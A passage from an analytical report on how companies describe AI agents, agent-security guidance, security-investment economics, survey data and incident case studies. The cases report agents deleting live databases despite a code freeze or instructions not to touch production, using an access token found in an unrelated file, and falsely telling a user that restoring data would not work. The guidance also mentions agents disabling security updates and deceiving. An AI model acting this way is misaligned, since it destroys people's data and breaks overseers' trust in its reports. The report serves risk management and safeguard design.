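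Salvaggio also warns fellow critics not to rely on the complaint that AI "doesn't even work", since a system that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job. Similarly, a manager who thinks an agent is useless has little reason to protect the company from it, but has good reason to if they think it is useful but thoughtless. Some sceptics resist conceding even that AI works. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* quotes Emily Bender's "Ugh" in response to the opening words of Salvaggio's article, "AI technology is advancing".

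Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the five Princeton researchers, have milder doubts and still recommend strict controls. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they regard it as a tool that people can control and think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion. They recommend least privilege, auditing and monitoring, along with ideas from engineering such as fail-safes and circuit breakers. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when it passes a set threshold. For the invoice agent, a circuit breaker might halt all payments if more than five go to new accounts within an hour.

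They do not want a person to approve every action, because the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They are equally wary of leaving safety to the model's judgement. A model can judge whether a request is malicious only if it knows a lot about the person making it and the circumstances, so a company that relies on this judgement has to give the model access to more data. To decide whether a supplier's story is plausible, an invoice agent might need contracts, old emails and staff calendars, and an attacker could then extract all of these through the agent. In this case, describing the model as humanlike leads the company to give it looser permissions.

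Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried about goals. They say the most speculative risk they consider is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against its users' intentions. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them as quickly as possible would fail early tests, long before anyone gave it an important job. The Australian gym-booking assistant did reach a real customer's account, but the stakes were low, and that is roughly the kind of setting where they expect such failures to appear. Their argument concerns catastrophes, so a manager would be stretching it by using it to dismiss the chance that an agent will bend a payment rule. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true.

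These sceptics would all reject a safeguard that works only if the model understands what it is doing. A manager can apply the same test to each entry in a risk register. A payment limit in the bank's software passes, but an instruction in the prompt to "be alert to fraud" fails. The instruction may still be worth including because it takes almost no effort to add.

### What human and mechanical words leave out

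Critics of describing AI in human terms think it affects who takes responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to the phrase "AI makes a decision" because it conflates the system's output with a person's choice to act on it. People also choose the system's data, thresholds and setting. The commentary recommends that laws use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for systems and keep "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could state that a named contractor runs a face-matching program trained on specified data and using a defined threshold.

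Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) make a similar case in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. They want people to treat generative AI systems as products, and to say "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "the chatbot changed its mind". They argue that human-like language helps developers avoid blame for harm that their design choices could have prevented. Both articles are mainly about law and public debate, but the point also applies to a company's risk register. "The head of accounts payable let the agent pay up to $50,000 a day without approval" is a more useful entry than "The agent decided to pay", because it names a person the company can question and a setting that person can change. The experiment in which some managers took less responsibility for an "AI employee" also suggests that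 human-like language can weaken accountability, though the effect appeared only in a small subgroup.

Both articles also assert that these systems have no intentions and understand nothing, but the argument about responsibility does not depend on that. A company could owe a customer a refund even if it believed that its agent had intentions and understood things, just as employers are responsible for much of what their staff do at work. The Princeton University researchers cite a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents produce.

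Mechanical language can also mislead, by hiding an agent's persistence. "The software modified booking records" is true of the gym assistant, but it leaves out that the changes served the user's request and that a different obstacle might have led to different changes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) adds that the assistant could not undo its removal of the other customer from the waiting list.

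In an example from the agencies' guidance, an agent with the task of maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. How an engineer describes the problem could affect the repair. An engineer who records it as "updates disabled, configuration error" will switch the updates back on, but the agent still has the same task and may switch them off again. An engineer who writes that the agent "wants to avoid restarts" is more likely to change the task or remove the agent's access to the update settings, although Brookings and EPIC would reject the word "wants".

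A company can describe an agent's persistence without attributing a mind to it by describing its actions as a series rather than one at a time. "After each refusal, the agent submitted an altered request, eleven times in all" has no human-like verb that a lawyer would object to, and it helps the security team anticipate what the agent will do next. One of the verbs Brookings recommends, "optimize", even implies repeated adjustment towards a target.

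Metaphors can hide parts of a system too. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) points out that a flock of birds has no leader, whereas some agentic systems have an orchestration layer, software that assigns work to the agents. A company that took the metaphor literally might inspect each agent but overlook the software directing them.

### What official guidance describes instead

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, and its partners largely avoid the question of what a model is in the joint guidance they released on 1 May. They describe an agent by its parts, its permissions and what it does. They use "goals" to mean measurable targets that come from a user's directions, such as keeping a server running, so an agent can have a goal in this sense whether or not it wants anything.

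They sort the risks into five categories. The middle column below lists their examples, and the last column applies each category to the invoice agent.

| Category | The agencies' example | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person using it | The agent can edit bank details, which paying invoices does not require |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | The agent pays a supplier whom the company suspended an hour ago |
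| Behaviour | An update agent obeys a malicious insider's request to "clean up the firewall logs" and deletes them | The agent reuses an order number to clear an invoice by Friday |
| Structural | One agent invents an output and others accept it as true | A matching agent invents an order number and a paying agent relies on it |
| Accountability | Several agents share in approving a payment and nobody can trace the error | The log shows an approval but not which agent or setting produced it |

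A manager working through these categories would find most of the risks in the earlier table, including several that each description omits. The behaviour category alone covers malicious prompts, misread instructions and shortcuts that follow the wording of a task but miss its purpose. The manager would have to fill it in whether they thought the agent was autocomplete or thought it had plans.

The agencies do not stay neutral throughout. They put "awareness" in quotation marks and write of actions that "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", which leaves open what the agent is really doing. But in the next paragraph they state that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception and for hiding their true intentions. They recommend that companies compare an agent's reports with the logs and its current objective with the approved one, and neither check depends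 on that claim.

The guidance also contains the first half of the "only software" argument. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and want companies to manage them within existing security frameworks. But they add that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and they list many extra measures. Under the guidance, designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to its own logs, and a person should review any request to delete records. Companies should increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it after failures.

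NIST and OWASP also define risks by what happens. As the Princeton researchers quote it, NIST's request for advice divided the new risks from agents into attacks, deliberately planted backdoors and harmful behaviour by "uncompromised models". The last category covers both agents that make random mistakes and agents that pursue the wrong objective, so NIST did not have to say which is more common. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused privileges among the ten main risks. It calls agents "goal-driven", but a company can restrict a tool without accepting that description.

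OWASP has also added a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. It limits how much an agent can do unprompted, in addition to the limits that least privilege sets on what the agent can access. For example, the invoice agent might keep its permission to pay $50,000 a day but start a payment run only when a clerk tells it to.

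People who disagree about models can still agree on permission controls, because these "do not depend on the system's internal state", as *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) puts it. The paper raises the opposite concern to David C's. It warns that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn to appear safe, as a clever criminal might pass a psychological test, but it still recommends limits on what the system can do.

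A list of behaviours and permissions helps a company choose safeguards, but not decide how much to spend on them. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They do not say how likely a fraudulent payment is, so the likelihood in the register still depends on what the manager believes about the agent.

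## Whether companies spend too little on safeguards for agents

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much to spend on security, and it gives underinvestment an exact meaning.

### The right amount to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, imagine a company that can buy security a dollar at a time. Let $v$ be the chance of a loss if the company spends nothing extra, $L$ the size of the loss, and $S(z,v)$ the chance that remains after it spends $z$. The company should choose $z$ to maximise

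$$[v-S(z,v)]\,L-z$$

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost of achieving it. Each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. If it stops sooner, it has underinvested.

Gordon and Loeb study several formulas for $S$. The simplest is

$$S(z,v)=\frac{v}{\alpha z+1}$$

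where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives the best budget:

$$\frac{v\alpha L}{(\alpha z+1)^2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad z^*=\frac{\sqrt{v\alpha L}-1}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a company larger than the one with the invoice agent could lose $5 million in a year through its agents, and α is 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 of safeguards halves the chance of a loss, and the next $100,000 reduces it to a third of its original level. If the true chance without safeguards is 20%, the best budget is about $216,000. The table shows what the company pays, on average, when its manager believes that chance is higher or lower than 20%.

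| Manager's estimate | Budget | True chance of a loss that remains | Expected loss plus budget | Extra cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | $216,000 | 6.3% | $532,000 | none |
| 5% | $58,000 | 12.6% | $691,000 | $158,000 |
| 2% or less | $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $468,000 |
| 80% | $532,000 | 3.2% | $691,000 | $158,000 |

A manager who estimates the risk at 5% stops spending on safeguards when another dollar would still save four. If the estimate is 2% or less, the manager spends nothing, because even the first dollar would seem to save no more than a dollar.

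With this formula, an estimate four times too high costs exactly as much as one four times too low, but the overestimate is easier for a company to notice. The overcautious company pays its $532,000 every year, while the careless one usually goes several years without a loss. The careless company's manager may reasonably feel vindicated until the year it loses $5 million.

The best budget is often smaller than people expect. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of formulas, it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without safeguards. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) restate this result as the starting point for their own model in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. In the example, the best budget is 22% of the expected loss and about 4% of the $5 million at stake.

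The 37% ceiling assumes that safeguards have no start-up cost, which is doubtful for a company buying its first system for monitoring agents. It also assumes that attackers don't react to what the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that Gordon-Loeb budgets are generally too low for a broad range of vulnerabilities. In that model, a defender may sensibly spend as much as the whole potential loss. Callegaro and colleagues instead drop the assumption that a company sets its budget once. In their model, attacks come in clusters and protection wears out, so a company does better if it can spend more straight after an attack. Both changes matter for an agent that reads email from strangers, and adding a rational attacker suggests that $216,000 is too little.

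### What companies report about their agents

To apply the model to real agents, a researcher would need to know how much companies lose, how much they spend and how well each safeguard works. Callegaro and colleagues say there is too little public data on losses even from ordinary cyberattacks. The 2026 surveys asked about incidents, controls and plans rather than these figures.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Cequence Security, which sells software for monitoring and restricting agents, sponsored the survey. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, so some may have had few agents that could misbehave.

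The 65% includes any company where an agent acted outside "its intended scope or authorized access", in the wording TechInformed reports. It combines 29% who reported measurable impact and 36% who reported a near miss. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* lists data exposure, disruption, financial consequences and damage to reputation as examples of impact. More than half of the 65% therefore comes from companies where a safeguard or an alert employee caught the problem in time. But 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and some of the third who knew of no incident may not have been looking for one.

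The largest survey is by the research firm Vanson Bourne, which polled 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control how it uses AI. But 87% also said that AI projects needed faster authorisation, so respondents could have wanted a "better" way because they were tired of slow approvals or because they were afraid of what an agent might do. The question also covered all kinds of AI, including chatbots and predictive analytics. The article names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

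Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a survey of 107 enterprises by the technology news site VentureBeat. "Spending" here means the fees a company pays for the tokens its agents process, not money the agents pay to suppliers. To control these fees, 21% relied only on records they read afterwards. Another quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which slows a runaway agent's spending but doesn't stop it, so the share with no way to stop the spending may be higher than 21%. A company without a cap on token fees could still have strict limits on what its agents pay suppliers.

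VentureBeat also asked whether companies let agents change live software based on automated tests, without human review. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deployed agents said they already did this for some changes or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August, the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Only 32% already allowed it in August. The share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

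That is a large change for one month, and VentureBeat polled a different, self-selected group of readers and panel members each time. August's 140 respondents included more people with the final say on AI purchases. Plumb points out that the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job titles doesn't explain the drop. But the two samples may have differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same surveys, and it is unlikely that so many companies adopted new software in a month.

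Companies' spending plans showed little sign of greater caution. In both months, about 30% expected human review to be the reliability investment that grew most, while the share choosing safety and policy evaluation fell from 16% to 11%. However, keeping a person in the approval process takes staff time, which may never appear in a reliability budget.

### Sponsors, and a source without them

In June, Economist Enterprise (2026) published a survey of more than 800 people, supported by the data-security company Rubrik, in which 98% of organisations had already had a disruptive incident related to an agent. Two months later, EMA's figure for measurable impact was 29%. The gap probably reflects differences in the samples and in what was counted, rather than a large improvement in safety, since "disruptive" can cover anything from a stolen database to an afternoon spent restarting a stuck program.

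A company that sells protection for agents benefits when a survey makes agents look dangerous. Without inventing anything, it can ask questions that almost nobody would answer with "no", such as whether controls could be more effective, or combine several answers into one figure. Apono, which sells tools for managing access, reported that 98% of security staff said concerns had slowed projects, added review steps or reduced their scope, according to 24x7. In that figure, a company that added one review step counts the same as one that halved its plans. A sponsor can also add its own interpretation. In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, 23% reported full visibility of their agents, and the accompanying report calls even that figure a likely overestimate, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*.

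The answers could still be accurate, including Cequence's figure of 33% for agents with least privilege. But a security vendor has little reason to ask whether a customer's existing controls are good enough for what its agents do, and more reason to ask which are missing.

Annual reports are less prone to this problem because companies write them for shareholders and regulators. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports by companies listed in Britain. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of reports in 2025 had what Jaworski and Sutton call substantive disclosure. These reports explained how the harm could come about and gave details of the company's response, such as a particular control or a numerical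 target. Most of the other reports that mentioned AI as a risk only named an area of risk.

American filings show a similar rise. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched filings from more than 7,000 public companies and found that the share mentioning AI among their risks grew from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that the share among the large companies in the S&P 500 index rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Far fewer companies disclose oversight of AI. Morrison (2026), in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*, cites a review of more than 3,000 US companies in which only 245, about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI.

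These documents are also biased. Lawyers help write them, and National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". A US company that leaves out a serious risk may face a lawsuit, so it has a reason to mention AI whether or not anyone there is worried. It also has a reason to be vague about its controls, because investors could later hold it to the details. Many of the risks don't involve the company's own agents. In the British reports, the most common category was strategic and competitive risk, and the passages on cybersecurity were often about criminals using AI for phishing.

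Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of nearly ten thousand annual reports described harm an AI system had caused. This is hard to reconcile with 29% of large organisations suffering measurable impact, unless most of the incidents were too small to report to shareholders or companies chose not to disclose them. Jaworski and Sutton think their count reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen. Annual reports show that boards have heard of AI risk, but not what likelihood a manager entered in the risk register or what budget followed.

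### Why a missing control is not proof

Gordon and Loeb begin their paper with a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a security breach within a year, and infer that many firms seem to invest too little in security. Their model doesn't support that inference. In their worked example, a company that spends the right amount still has a 6.3% chance of losing $5 million. Among 1,000 such companies, about 63 would lose that much in a year even though they hadn't underinvested.

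A small budget is equally ambiguous. All four companies below could lose $5 million through their agents and spend about $58,000 on safeguards.

| Company | Chance of a loss without safeguards | Chance that remains | Has it underinvested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its manager believes the chance is 5% | 20% | 12.6% | Yes |
| Its agents have few permissions | 5% | 3.2% | No |
| Customers and insurers bear three quarters of any loss | 20% | 12.6% | Not by its own accounts, but yes once everyone's losses count |
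| Its safeguards do 26 times as much per dollar | 20% | 1.2% | No |

An outsider who saw only the budgets couldn't tell these companies apart. The company whose safeguards work so well is a plausible case. Removing a permission that an agent never uses takes a few minutes and may prevent more harm than an expensive monitoring system, so spending is a poor measure of protection.

Leaving out a control can also be the right choice. If an agent only drafts replies for a person to send, a log of every action may not be worth its cost. In Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas, some systems are so vulnerable that protecting them isn't worth the money. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the best budget is zero if the initial vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. A company with an agent in the upper range should probably switch it off.

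The EMA survey does contain some more convincing evidence of underinvestment. About 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or formally ended, and according to the report, many of these agents still had working credentials and access to live systems. An abandoned agent produces nothing of value, and revoking its credentials costs almost nothing, so leaving them in place is a mistake under nearly any values of $v$, $L$ and α. The missing inventories are also evidence of underinvestment, because a company that doesn't know which agents it has could be spending the right amount only by luck.

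Some companies also seem to underestimate the risk of giving agents too much access. Only 33% of respondents gave agents least privilege, while 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. So at least 61% were confident without applying least privilege. Some of them may restrict access tightly under another name, but any who don't are underestimating a risk, and that kind of error leads to the $58,000 budget.

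### Other reasons for weak safeguards

Doubts about whether models understand are one possible reason for that error. Several others would leave a company looking much the same from outside.

Pressure to deploy is the reason companies mention most readily. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which the published summary attributes to competition. In Vanson Bourne's survey, by contrast, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, and only 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. But the priorities people report may be more flattering than the ones they act on.

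A company that counts the cost of delay may be right to spend less on safeguards. If each dollar of safeguards also costs the company a dollar in postponed revenue, the best budget in the worked example falls from $216,000 to about $124,000. Slow safeguards can also lead teams to bypass them. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews that Amazon Web Services held with 154 executives. Some of their organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that took days, and teams facing a month's wait for a two-week experiment sometimes stopped asking for permission.

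The price of safeguards matters even without delays. A small company may need the same monitoring system as a large one, and a fixed price of $100,000 can exceed the benefit when the potential loss is modest.

Unclear ownership probably explains the abandoned pilots better than any belief about language models. When each pilot ended, nobody had the job of closing the accounts. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI, and only 18% had full control over AI investment decisions, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. A manager who rates an agent's risk correctly but controls no money can't buy the safeguards. In the same survey, decision rights were clear and consistently applied at 61% of the organisations. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision.

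Companies may also lack people who know what to buy. The Conference Board found that 51% of S&P 500 companies disclosed technology skills among their directors, but under 3% disclosed AI expertise. In the model, a lack of skill reduces α, since badly chosen safeguards do less per dollar. But halving α raises the best budget in the example to about $247,000, because the company has to pay more for its protection. The best budget falls only when safeguards become so ineffective that there is little point in buying them.

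The losses may also fall on someone else. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) argues that such losses can make it rational for a firm to spend less on security than would be best for society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents, warning of firms that "capture the upside of speed while socializing the downside of risk", and recommends making those who deploy agents liable for the expected harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also treats incentives for AI safety as similar in structure to those for information security. Executives at such companies can face this incentive whether they believe an agent is highly intelligent, deceptive or only predicting text.

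Insurance could correct part of this by charging careless companies more. But according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most of the risk from agents falls under existing policies that don't mention them, and insurers haven't priced it. Premiums then give a company no reason to restrict its agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature approach to governing autonomous agents. The gap between the two figures exaggerates the underwriters' error, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

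Excessive trust in the model is a rival explanation to the main hypothesis, because it is nearly the opposite belief but can lead to the same weak controls. A manager may let an agent pay invoices unsupervised because they think it understands them, or because they think it is harmless autocomplete. Among Vanson Bourne's respondents, 45% believed that people in their company used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, which suggests something like excessive trust. EMA's 94% figure reflects trust in the company's own permission settings rather than in the model. Cequence's press release includes a comment that confidence in governance is a trap that leads organisations to "stop investing in monitoring", but the published results don't compare how much confident and worried companies invest.

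The results of these surveys make it less likely that dismissive beliefs are the main cause of weak safeguards, although the surveys don't seem to have asked about understanding or goals. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of agents. In the Rubrik survey, 86% of IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. People who regarded agents as harmless text predictors would presumably have worried less. But the people who worry may not approve the budgets, and a survey about the dangers of agents may attract people who already fear them.

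Apono's results suggest another reason why companies that worry about agents may not spend more on security. A company that delays an agent or gives it less to do reduces its potential loss without buying anything. In the worked example, reducing the potential loss from $5 million to $1 million lowers the best budget from $216,000 to about $41,000. Such a company would look negligent in a comparison of security budgets, even though it had acted on its concerns.

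### What data would separate the causes

A useful study would start with the managers who set permissions and budgets for particular agents, at companies where many teams use the same kind of agent. It would ask them whether the model understands its task and has goals, and separately how often they think it makes mistakes. The researchers would then collect each agent's permissions, approval rules and monitoring costs, and estimate

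$$\text{safeguards}_{ij}=a_j+b\,\text{belief}_{ij}+c\,\text{circumstances}_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

for manager $i$ in company $j$. The term $a_j$ absorbs whatever managers in one company share, such as its insurance, its competitors and its attitude to risk. "Circumstances" would include the team's deadlines, its skills, what the agent can access and whether the manager controls the budget, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains unexplained. A negative $b$ would mean that managers with deflationary beliefs have weaker safeguards than colleagues in similar circumstances, and a positive one would favour the rival hypothesis.

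The researchers would also need the likelihood estimates each manager entered in the risk register. If managers who call the model autocomplete enter the same figures as everyone else but still spend less, the belief is not reducing their spending by lowering their estimates of risk. They may have less money, or less patience with security reviews. A manager who left an agent's permissions broad for convenience may also find it comforting later to say that the agent only predicts text, so the researchers would have to record beliefs before the agent went live. Randomly varying how managers' training material describes the agent would deal with this problem more reliably.

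Even clear evidence that a belief lowers spending would not show that the lower spending is too low. If most managers think like the one who estimated 80%, a belief that makes them spend less could bring them closer to the right budget. To find out, researchers would need data on actual losses, including near misses and harm to customers, which insurers are probably best placed to collect. In the worked example, the manager's mistake doubles the yearly chance of a loss from 6.3% to 12.6%. By a conventional calculation, a study would have to follow about 330 companies whose managers make this mistake, and as many whose managers don't, for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

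## How companies explain incidents involving agents

When an agent does damage, the company that ran it has to decide what went wrong and what to change. Its explanation may affect how its staff describe the next agent and what they spend on controlling it, which is the last of the four links between a description and a budget. Companies rarely publish their risk registers, but after an embarrassing incident they often publish an explanation and a list of new safeguards, which outsiders can compare.

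### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, went down for 13 hours. In February 2026, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. They said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a summary by GeekWire, a technology news site. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

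Amazon said in a public statement that the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault lay in a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and Amazon said the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon called the event brief and extremely limited but did not give its length. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, failed, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it.

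Amazon also told reporters that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that users configure which actions Kiro can take.

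The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial applied only to AWS.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The outage required a role with permission to delete a live environment, and someone or something to use that permission. A narrower role would have prevented Kiro from deleting anything, but an engineer doing the repair by hand with the same role would have caused the outage only by also choosing to delete the environment. Amazon is right that this could happen with any tool, but companies assessing the risk also need to know how likely it is. If, hypothetically, an engineer deleted the environment once in 1,000 such repairs and an agent did so once in 100, the same misconfigured role would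 be ten times as dangerous when the agent used it. Nobody outside Amazon can supply the real figures. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon said that AI was not to blame for the outage, but it still added "numerous safeguards". It named one of them, mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Peer review fits the "user error" explanation because it applies to people as well as agents. It would also have been a sensible response to a misbehaving agent, since it involves a colleague who did not configure the tool. Amazon may also have changed Kiro without announcing it.

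Amazon had commercial reasons to prefer its explanation. It sells Kiro to customers, and Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of employees to use the tool every week. The explanation may still be correct, and "misconfigured role" at least identifies a setting that someone can fix.

### The reference that disappeared

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document prepared for a meeting about these incidents. The document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

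Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools "in any way", that none involved AI-written code, and that the meeting was a routine weekly one. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred" from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

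This works if "cause" means the thing Amazon most wants to fix. An engineer can check advice before acting on it, and a well-designed system limits the damage if the engineer doesn't. But an agent can pass on advice from an old wiki without its date, which an engineer reading the wiki directly might notice. If that is what happened, limiting the damage from mistakes and making the agent show the age of its sources are both good remedies. The phrase "unrelated to AI" makes the second easy to overlook.

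The deletion may have an innocent explanation, such as a colleague correcting a draft that overstated the pattern. Amazon's reply doesn't settle the matter, because it covers the incidents of one week, while the deleted reference was to a trend over several months. If AI-assisted changes had contributed to that trend, the deletion removed the line that would have prompted the people at the meeting to fund a response.

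Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, wrote to staff that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the extra measures covered about 335 systems for 90 days.

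Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This could be true even if it has added friction to changes in certain systems, provided the friction applies to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Such a rule takes more staff time than one covering only AI-assisted changes, but nobody has to work out which changes involved AI.

A company can spend a great deal on approvals and get very little for it if people don't do the reviews. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people were so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression.

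### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he tried it and got the data back.

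Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He said the agent had deleted the data, but the safeguards he announced changed what the agent could access. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its system for undoing changes, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and in the same post complained that it "ignores all orders". He later said he should have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

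DataTalks.Club offers free courses on data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course database on the night of 26 February 2026 and described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He manages his servers and databases with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them to match a written plan and keeps a list of everything it controls. Grigorev was working on a new laptop without that list, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and started to create duplicates. He stopped it and told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove them.

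Grigorev then copied the old list from his previous computer, and did not notice when the agent replaced the new list with it. The agent proposed deleting everything on the list with a single command, which it described as cleaner and simpler, and Grigorev let it. The command destroyed the live platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS restored a hidden copy 24 hours later.

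Grigorev wrote that "this incident was my fault". The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, and he had refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had explicitly told the agent not to touch production. He could have used that instruction to blame the agent, but he still blamed a process that "made it possible for Claude to reach production at all". He teaches Terraform and found the episode embarrassing. His explanation is more credible than most because it reflected badly on him.

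He set up backups that Terraform does not control, a nightly test that restores one of them, and deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He moved the list to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. But he kept development and production in one AWS account, because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person.

The third case is PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with a password or key while working in a test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database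 and its backups. On Saturday morning, rental firms that used the software had no record of bookings for people who came to collect cars.

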